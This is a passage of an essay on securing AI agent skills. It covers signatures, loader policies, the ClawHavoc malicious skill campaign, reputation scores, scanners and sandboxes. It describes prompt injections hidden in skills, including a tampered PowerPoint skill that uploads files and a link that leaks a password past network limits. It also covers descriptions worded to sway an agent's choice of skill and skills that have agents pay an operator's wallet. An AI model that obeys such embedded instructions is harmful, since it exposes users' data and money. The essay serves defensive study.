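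The third premise fits Li and colleagues' finding that the format has no boundary between instructions and data. Phan cites a study, SkillJect, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 5% of direct injections but 97.5% of those inside skills. The attackers had refined the skills automatically, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the figures suggest that a model can respond very differently to the same kind of instruction depending on how it arrives. This difference doesn't protect Tomas, because the model is more likely to follow instructions that arrive in a skill.

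The fifth premise leaves out an intermediate option, in which an agent could ignore instructions in web pages and receipts but follow those in its skills folder. Phan accepts that defences based on a text's origin can work this way. They are consistent with the conclusion, because the folder is a signal from outside the text. But it is a weak signal if malware, a copied project and the agent can all write to the folder. A signature that the loader checks is much harder to imitate.

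Phan suggests that the platform tell the model when it has verified a skill. This signal has to stay outside the prompt text, because a malicious skill could otherwise include the same message. It is safer for the loader to act on the verification result and withhold any skill that fails.

#### What the signal leaves open

The main objection to relying on signatures is that a valid one identifies a skill's source but doesn't show that the skill's instructions serve the user. If Claude Code had required Anthropic's signature on the PowerPoint skill, it would have rejected the altered copy. But if the researchers had published that copy under their own names and Tomas had accepted their key, the signature would have been valid and the presentation would still have gone to their server.

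Phan accepts this, and considers having the model check who benefits from an instruction. An attacker can lie about that too, for example by claiming the agent must withhold some information to protect the reader, and a model that can recognize the lie probably didn't need the rule.

Metere builds the objection into the loader's rules. A valid signature from a trusted key lets a skill load, but the skill counts as unverified until someone authorized to do so has examined or tested it. Until then, a person has to approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using the skill. Phan's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that an outside signal can distinguish Mara's text from a stranger's, not that an agent should follow any signed skill. Tomas still has to decide how far to trust Mara.

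### The word "verified" and a verified signature

When two skills do the same job, the agent often chooses between them by their descriptions, which the publishers write. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* reports an experiment on how easily a publisher can influence that choice. The researchers made four copies of each of 100 ClawHub skills and added one sentence to each copy's description. The sentence was an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to choose the skill, a claim that it was up to date, or a claim that it was trustworthy.

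The researchers generated five realistic requests for each original skill. In each trial, an agent received one request, the original skill and one altered copy. There were 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the agents picked the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Exaggeration and direct orders worked best, but claims of trustworthiness also influenced the choice.

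The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to the paper, the two skills differed only in the added sentence, but in the printed examples the altered copy's name also ends in "-pro". Some of the preference may come from that suffix. Testing copies with the new name but without the added sentence would show how much.

One trust claim in the paper's examples is "This skill is trusted by cybersecurity teams", but none of the examples contains the word "verified". The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of "verified", though the word would probably have some effect, since "trusted" did.

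Anyone can type "verified" into a skill's description, and the loader will pass it on to the model, whereas a verified signature depends on a key that Tomas already accepts. The agent's interface should therefore show the result of the check in a separate place that the publisher can't edit. The loader should also leave skills that fail the check off the list it gives the model, so that a persuasive description can't get them chosen.

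### A policy for the loader

A loader needs fixed rules for handling skills that fail the check, and those rules depend on whether someone is there to respond. Tomas can look at a warning while he works, but if his firm processes claims automatically at night, nobody will see one until morning.

| State of the skill | Someone is present | Nobody is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsigned | Keep it off the list until the user approves this exact digest | Refuse it, unless an administrator has approved the digest |
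| Changed since approval | Block it, show the changes, and offer the original or a new review | Refuse the altered copy, use a stored good copy if there is one, and send an alert |
| Signed by an unknown key | Show the identity from the certificate and treat the skill as unsigned | Refuse it |
| Revoked | Block it, with the reason and any safe replacement | Refuse it, stop any session that is using it, and send an alert |

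If a skill fits more than one row, the loader should apply the strictest. It also has to record which skills were signed, so that an attacker can't get the milder treatment for unsigned skills by deleting the signature.

The rule in the row for unsigned skills has to be easy to follow, because nearly all skills are unsigned and Tomas may have written some of them himself. He can approve the digest of his own skill with one click, and he has to approve again only when the files change.

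Phan's proposal is more lenient when a user is present, because the platform warns them about a skill that fails its check and lets them decide. When nobody is present, the platform refuses both failed and unverified skills. However, people stop reading warnings, and Phan cites an estimate that about 85% of users accept all cookies within seconds of seeing the banner. Metere similarly expects people who have to approve every action to start approving without looking. Unsigned skills are normal, so it is reasonable to ask the user about them. The table has the loader block a signed skill that has changed on disk before offering a review, because such a change is unusual and possibly dangerous.

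Revocation is hardest when a skill is already in use. Metere wants the loader to remove such a skill before the agent's next controlled action, but lists the details as an open problem. Deleting the skill's folder doesn't remove its text from the conversation, where the model can still follow it. Ending the session is a cruder fix that avoids this problem, but it may leave a claim half finished, so the loader should also record what the agent had already done.

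If the list of withdrawn releases is out of date, a loader could show a warning and continue for a day or so when someone is present, but it should stop when running unattended.

### What agent products enforce

No major agent product seems to document a signature check each time it loads a skill. Schmotz and colleagues found that in October 2025 Claude Code would load an altered copy of an Anthropic skill. Claude's web version stopped their script from uploading anything, but only because it limited network access to package managers. The researchers got around this by having Claude present a link whose address contained a password from a set of slides. The password would leak if the user opened the link.

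The tools that do enforce something cover different parts of the policy:

| Tool | What it enforces | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vercel's `skills` | The archive's digest, for sites that use Cloudflare's index format | At installation |
| Stacklok's `thv skill sync` | The digests in a lockfile | When someone runs the command |
| NVIDIA's procedure with `model-signing` | The signature and, in strict mode, the absence of added files | When the user runs the program |
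| haiku.skills | A valid signature from a configured identity, though it still loads unsigned skills | At loading |
| enclawed | Signatures on modules, from keys in a locked list | At loading |
| SIGIL | A match with the approved record, and declared permissions | At each load, in a research prototype |

haiku.skills is a library for developers who build their own agents, so most users won't benefit from its check unless the developer turns it on. enclawed is an open-source version of a personal AI assistant with stricter controls, and its row rests on Metere's description. He works for the company of the same name. The experiments in his paper test whether the log of approved actions matches what the agent did and whether the software blocks harmful messages, and they don't measure how well the seven loading steps keep out bad skills.

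A firm that doesn't want to wait for its agent's vendor to add a check can put a small program in front of the agent. The program verifies every skill folder, including those in the current project, and starts the agent only if they all pass. This catches edits that malware made before the agent starts, but not edits made during the session, so the firm should also make the folders read-only for the agent.

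## When the author is malicious

A loader that blocks every unsigned or altered skill will still load a harmful one if its author signed it. If Mara herself adds the fifth step, which sends Tomas's receipts and bank details to her, every check passes because the skill is exactly what she meant to publish.

### From "validly signed" to "safe to load"

Anyone who treats a valid signature as a sign of safety relies on five premises about the author and the skill:

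| Premise | What a valid signature shows | How the premise can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key is the author's | Someone used the matching private key | A thief copies the key, or a stranger's code runs in the author's release job, as at TanStack |
| The author is who he seems | The key belongs to a certain account or address, if a certificate ties it to one | Tomas mistakes `mara-lind-tools` for Mara |
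| He means well | Nothing | Mara adds the fifth step |
| He is competent | Nothing | Mara signs version 1.2 with the bug in `total.py` |
| The skill suits this user | Nothing | Mara's firm pays a daily allowance, but Tomas's firm pays only actual costs |

Cryptography strongly supports the premise about the key and partly supports the one about identity. The other three concern Mara's intentions, her programming ability and Tomas's job, none of which affect how a signature is calculated. Even if all five premises are true, the skill may fetch something harmful while it runs.

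A signature could still be useful evidence if malicious authors signed less often than honest ones. Suppose an invented registry has 1,000 skills, 10 of them malicious. If half of the honest authors sign but only one of the malicious ones does, the registry has 496 signed skills, of which 1 is malicious (0.2%), and 504 unsigned skills, of which 9 are malicious (1.8%). Tomas would be right to prefer a signed one. If the registry then makes signing mandatory and free, all the malicious authors sign too, and a signature no longer helps him avoid their skills, because 1% of signed skills are malicious, the same as in the registry as a whole.

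### ClawHavoc

The best-known attack on a skill registry came from people who published under their own accounts. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those apparently belonged to one campaign. By February 16 the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and the number known to be malicious had risen to 824.

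Most of the skills posed as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarizers and Gmail integrations. Their documentation looked professional but had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Another 29 skills had names similar to ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped the tool's name.

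VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, a secondhand report of research by the security company Antiy, ties the 1,184 packages to only 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. According to the article, any GitHub account more than a week old could publish to ClawHub.

Mandatory signing with a GitHub login would not have stopped this campaign, because the 12 accounts could have signed all 1,184 packages. It would hardly have slowed the attackers, since a program can sign a folder in seconds. It would have linked the 677 packages to one signer, but ClawHub already knew which account had uploaded them. The signatures would mainly have helped people who found copies elsewhere. They would also have protected anyone who had already saved the real ClawHub publisher's identity and checked it before installing a tool with a similar name.

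The Mac program itself had only an "ad hoc" signature, with a random identifier and no Apple developer certificate. Such a signature can reveal that a file has changed but doesn't identify who signed it. It would still satisfy a rule that requires only "a signature".

Six of the 341 skills used other methods. Two of these searched a betting market as promised, but a command hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the computer during a normal search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the command, and a signature would have covered both it and the working code.

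### One publisher and 85 brands

The largest study to confirm malicious behavior by running skills found another dominant publisher. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious, then ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, recording file access and network traffic. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills whose recordings showed something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

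One publisher created 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries, and all 85 contained the same 26 lines. The text assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, while the skill downloaded and ran a script from the publisher's server.

Whether signing would have stopped this publisher depends on whose signature the registry required. He could have signed all 85 skills from his own account. But if the registry had required a signature tied to a company's web domain for every skill published in that company's name, he would have had to break into 85 companies or stop using their names. The registry would also have needed a way to tell an official skill from a volunteer's honest skill for the same product. According to Liu and colleagues, the registries could have eliminated the campaign with very little effort by comparing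 new skills with one another, which requires no signatures.

Another skill in the study was a copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill with three added lines, which made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files. If users had expected the original author's signature, the copy would have failed the check. The copy closely resembles the altered PowerPoint skill from the October 2025 prompt-injection demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues and may have been taken from it, though Liu and colleagues don't mention this.

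The 157 are a lower bound. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a later study that ran skills without first selecting suspicious ones, points out that Liu and colleagues ran only 4.4% of their collection. Each run was limited to 60 seconds. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all 4,130 candidates would include about 80 missed attacks. In another 93.2% of the sample, the triggers never activated during the test, so nobody knows what those skills would have done.

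### Why the prevalence figures differ so much

Koi's count is 12% of ClawHub, while Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of a much larger collection as malicious. The difference is weak evidence that one registry was safer, because the studies counted differently. Koi examined a single marketplace in the middle of a campaign and counted hundreds of nearly identical uploads separately. Liu and colleagues used two indexes of public GitHub repositories and counted a skill only after they had seen it misbehave.

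Other studies support the view that a few attackers produce most of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a set of test skills for scanners, includes 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that they come from a few large campaigns. *Technical Report* (2026), which scanned ClawHub's archive and confirmed 76 malicious skills, also counts copies separately. It reports that attackers republish the same skill under a new name or author.

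Registries that check their skills also host malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detection tool that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that claim to run security checks.

### Skills that passed the later checks

ClawHub added automated scanning after the February reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. ClawHub's operators deleted all five and banned the accounts. (Palo Alto Networks, which Unit 42 belongs to, sells a Koi product, so these findings and Koi's are not entirely independent.)

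Two of the skills, aimed at users of the trading website TradingView, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. They appeared on May 17 with a new server and a different password-stealing program. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the February campaign. Signing wouldn't have stopped any of these. A signature check could have caught the publisher if he had kept an identity that ClawHub banned in February, but he could have opened another account. Investigators linked the third skill to the earlier campaign by the server's address, which attackers sometimes reuse even when they change accounts.

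The two skills that didn't steal passwords were `money-radar`, with its paid recommendations, and `letssendit`, which had each user's agent pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined `letssendit`, the operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated purchases for real demand.

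The operator of `letssendit` had little reason to avoid signing, because the scheme was written openly in SKILL.md and needed many users to join. But a signature tied to a verified legal name might have deterred him, since prosecutors could have used it to connect him to the wallet.

### What signing still gives

A registry already lists each account's uploads, so signatures are most useful once a skill has left the registry. Suppose Ines finds a harmful skill on a colleague's laptop after the registry has deleted it. If the folder is signed, she can identify the signer without the registry's help and search other registries for his skills. Without a signature, she has only the name in the frontmatter.

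Signatures also make it possible to enforce a ban on an author across registries. If ClawHub published a signed list of banned identities, Tomas's loader could reject every skill from the account with 677 packages, including ones nobody had examined yet. A list of bad digests would need 677 entries and would miss the next upload. However, banning an identity works only until the author signs with another identity, a behavior that *Technical Report* observes.

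Signing gives investigators a record that is hard to alter. If the author signed through Sigstore, the police can ask the login provider who was using the account at the time. But if the account was stolen, the evidence leads first to a victim. A malicious author can also claim that somebody stole his account, and the signature alone can't disprove it.

These benefits mostly come after someone has discovered the harm. To prevent attacks, an identity has to be tied to something the attacker doesn't want to lose.

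### The price of an identity

Signing alone hardly raises that price, because email addresses and GitHub accounts are free. The price rises if the registry also checks something scarce, such as a passport or a company registration. A simple model shows when this matters:

```
profit = N × (k × p × v − c) − F
```

All the numbers here are invented. The attacker uses N = 100 identities in a month. Each gets k = 40 installations before the registry bans it. A fraction p = 2% of installations lead to a theft, and each theft brings in v = $200. Malware rental and other fixed costs come to F = $1,000. Opening a free account takes c = $1 worth of his time, while a verified identity bought from someone else costs $120.

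Each identity brings in 40 × 0.02 × $200 = $160. With free accounts, his profit is 100 × ($160 − $1) − $1,000 = $14,900. The table adds a registry that bans him after only 10 installations, and an attacker who patiently builds up 4,000 installations under one identity before he turns malicious:

| Attack | Profit with free accounts | Profit with verified identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 identities, 40 installations each | $14,900 | $3,000 |
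| 100 identities, 10 installations each | $2,900 | −$9,000 |
| One identity, 4,000 installations | $14,999 | $14,880 |

In the top row, identity verification cuts the attacker's profit by 80%, but the attack is still profitable, so the victims lose the same $16,000. Faster bans alone also leave the attacker with a profit, but the two measures together turn it into a loss. A registry that pays for identity checks should also pay for faster detection, because the attacker loses money only if an identity costs more than it earns before it is banned.

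Neither measure does much against the patient attacker, who needs only one identity. The model leaves out the work of building a skill people want, which could be a bigger obstacle for him than getting the identity. Even so, expensive identities give attackers a reason to switch from hundreds of throwaway accounts to a few well-prepared ones. The Paperclip attacker had already combined the two approaches by starting with harmless copies of skills people wanted.

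#### Anonymous and small authors

Honest authors would have to pay for verification too. If 10,000 of them each spent $20 in fees and time, the total would be $200,000, and many have published one free skill and earn nothing from it. Mara might decide that `travel-claims` isn't worth the trouble, while a large company would hardly notice the cost. The registry could lose independent authors and still have nearly as many attackers.

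Some honest authors can't give their names. An employee may not want her employer to know about a skill that helps people check their wages. An author in a repressive country may risk arrest for one that helps journalists protect their files. Even if the registry never publishes the names, it has to store their identity documents, which a thief or a government could obtain.

A registry can make large campaigns harder without checking anyone's name. If new accounts could publish only five skills in their first month, the 12 ClawHavoc accounts could have uploaded 60 packages that month instead of 1,184. Uploading them all would have required 237 accounts. The limit wouldn't affect Mara, who has one skill. The registry could also accept a refundable deposit instead of a passport, though that excludes people who can't afford it or can't pay online.

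Anonymous authors can also sign with a key they keep for years. Tomas won't learn who the author is, but he can see that the new version came from the same person as the earlier ones, or from someone else who has the key. I would reserve legal identity checks for skills that need dangerous permissions, such as access to payments, and let anyone publish a skill that only formats text.

### Reputation scores and the patient attacker

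A long record of good releases could help users judge an author, even an anonymous one. SkillFortify, an open-source tool for checking skills, turns such evidence into a score. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, defines it as:

```
T = 0.3 × P + 0.3 × B + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × H
```

Each input is between 0 and 1. P is provenance, which covers signing and the author's verified identity. B is the result of an automated analysis of the skill's behavior, C is the skill's standing with the community, and H is its security history. The weights are defaults that a firm can change. Scores below 0.25 count as "unsigned", those from 0.25 as "signed", those from 0.5 as "community verified" and those from 0.75 as "formally verified".

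These names can be misleading. A new, unsigned skill from an anonymous author, with no users and no findings in the analysis, has P = 0, C = 0 and B = 1. If an empty history counts as clean, H is also 1 and the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which makes the skill "community verified" although nobody has used it. If H is 0 instead, the score is 0.3 and the unsigned skill counts as "signed".

Now take an attacker who publishes a useful expense skill under a verified identity and behaves well for a year. With invented values of 0.9 for P, 1 for B, 0.8 for C and 1 for H, he gets:

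```
0.27 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.93
```

His skill scores 0.93, or "formally verified". He then adds a sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent to send the receipts to him. If the analysis misses the sentence, the score doesn't change. If the analysis finds it and sets B to 0, the score is still 0.63, or "community verified", because the good identity, popularity and history outweigh the finding. Bhardwaj gives the example of a firm that requires at least this level for all production skills, and the malicious version would qualify by score alone. SkillFortify also reports the finding separately, so the firm should block the skill because of the finding, whatever its score.

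Scores also decay when an author stops updating a skill, to reflect the risk of unmaintained software. At the default rate, they halve about every 69 days. An honest author's skill that scores 0.93 and needs no changes would fall to about 0.47 in ten weeks and drop to the "signed" level. The attacker's malicious release counts as an update, so it brings his score back to 0.93.

Bhardwaj proves that positive evidence never lowers a score. This is fair to authors who improve their work, but the proof doesn't require the evidence to be gathered in good faith, and a patient attacker can also collect good reviews and clean releases.

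Until he turns malicious, the patient attacker has the same record as an honest author, so any formula based on that record gives both the same score, whatever its weights. Reputation can still make the attack more expensive. In the cost model, the single-identity attack would lose money if the attacker first had to put $20,000 worth of work into a good skill. But he might avoid that work by buying a popular skill from an author who wants to retire.

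A firm can limit the damage by using reputation only to decide which skills to review first. Each new version then has to pass its own checks, however good the earlier versions were.

### Signed capability declarations

A new version of a skill is easier to check if its author has to declare what the skill may do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* sets out four levels of support for such a declaration: unverified, declared, tested and formal. A skill starts as unverified, and the formal level requires a proof that a computer can check.

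The proof has to show that the skill stays within its declaration in every session, a property that the paper calls capability containment:

```
Π(τ) ⊆ D
```

Here τ is the record of everything the agent and the skill's scripts did or tried to do, Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in that record, and D is the declared set. Suppose Mara declares that `travel-claims` may read files, write files and run a script. The fifth step also needs network access, which isn't in D, so the agent software refuses the request. The failed attempt still counts as a violation, so the software also alerts Tomas's firm.

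A signature keeps others from widening the declaration unnoticed. The signed bundle can include the proof along with the skill, and the agent software rechecks the proof at startup instead of trusting whoever produced it. A loader could also compare each declaration with the previous one. If a patient attacker first requested network access in version 1.3, Tomas would see the new request and could consider it before accepting the update.

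A malicious author can get around this by requesting the capability from the beginning. A travel skill that fetches exchange rates has a good reason to use the network. The formula compares only kinds of capability, so a request to the central bank and one to the attacker's server both count as network access. The declaration therefore needs to list hosts as well, and somebody has to judge whether each is reasonable. Even with an honest declaration, a malicious skill can cause harm, as `money-radar` did with its documented download.

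SkillFortify also compares the capabilities a skill declares with those it finds in the skill's files. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declared capabilities through any behavior the analysis models. The proof doesn't cover prose that persuades the model to do something harmful. That is a large exception, because 84.2% of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious skills were in SKILL.md.

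In Bhardwaj's own test, SkillFortify detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. But a program generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, whereas real ones often use the network or run commands for good reasons. The tool found only 4 of 8 skills with deceptively similar names, since a folder doesn't show which name is the original. Signatures can help identify the original if Tomas already knows the real author's identity.

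### Scanners and sandboxes

Scanners that read a skill's files before installation vary widely in quality. In *MalSkillBench*'s test, Sentry's scanner found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones, about 23% by the reported figures. Another scanner, Skill Security Scan, found only 8.7% of the malicious skills.

Scanning catches careless attackers and known campaigns, but it works poorly against attackers who prepare for it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, found that disguised versions of malicious skills got past each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time.

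The alternative is to run the skill and watch what it does. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, which has an agent use the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It marks sensitive data and follows it through the agent's conversation, files and network requests. If a marked password leaves the computer, SkillDetonate flags the skill, however harmless its text looked.

SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of the artificial attacks in a benchmark, including disguised versions, with a false-positive rate of 2%. It caught 89.3% of attacks disguised by a different research group's method. It also detected an average of 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, which were chosen because their attacks could run in the sandbox. A run takes about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Cisco's scanner detected more of the real skills in their original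 form (98.6% against 87.6%), so it makes sense to run a fast scanner first and a sandbox afterwards.

The false-positive rate is less certain than the detection rates, because it comes from only 150 harmless samples, of which about three set off an alarm. Even if the 2% rate is right, most alarms could be false. If 0.16% of 100,000 skills were malicious, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, SkillDetonate would catch about 140 of the 160 malicious ones, at its detection rate for real skills, and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Only about one alarm in 15 would be correct. If 12% were malicious, as on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, about six alarms in seven would be correct. A registry would therefore need people to review the alarms, particularly when few skills are malicious.

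Most of the missed attacks didn't happen in the sandbox. In some cases the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. In others the attack needed a server that had gone offline or an account the researchers hadn't set up. Ji and colleagues also warn that a malicious skill can try to detect the sandbox and behave well there. A patient attacker doesn't need to do that, because his first versions are harmless. The registry therefore has to test every new version, and Tomas's agent still needs limits on files, network access and payments after the skill has passed.

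A sandbox test also finds only the kinds of harm it is designed to detect. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, 82 of which combined a harmless cover story with a hidden attack. Most of those 82 stole credentials or installed malware, which a sandbox can often observe. `letssendit`, however, did what its instructions described. A test could record the agent sending money to the operator's wallet, but someone would have to understand the scheme to recognize it as fraud.
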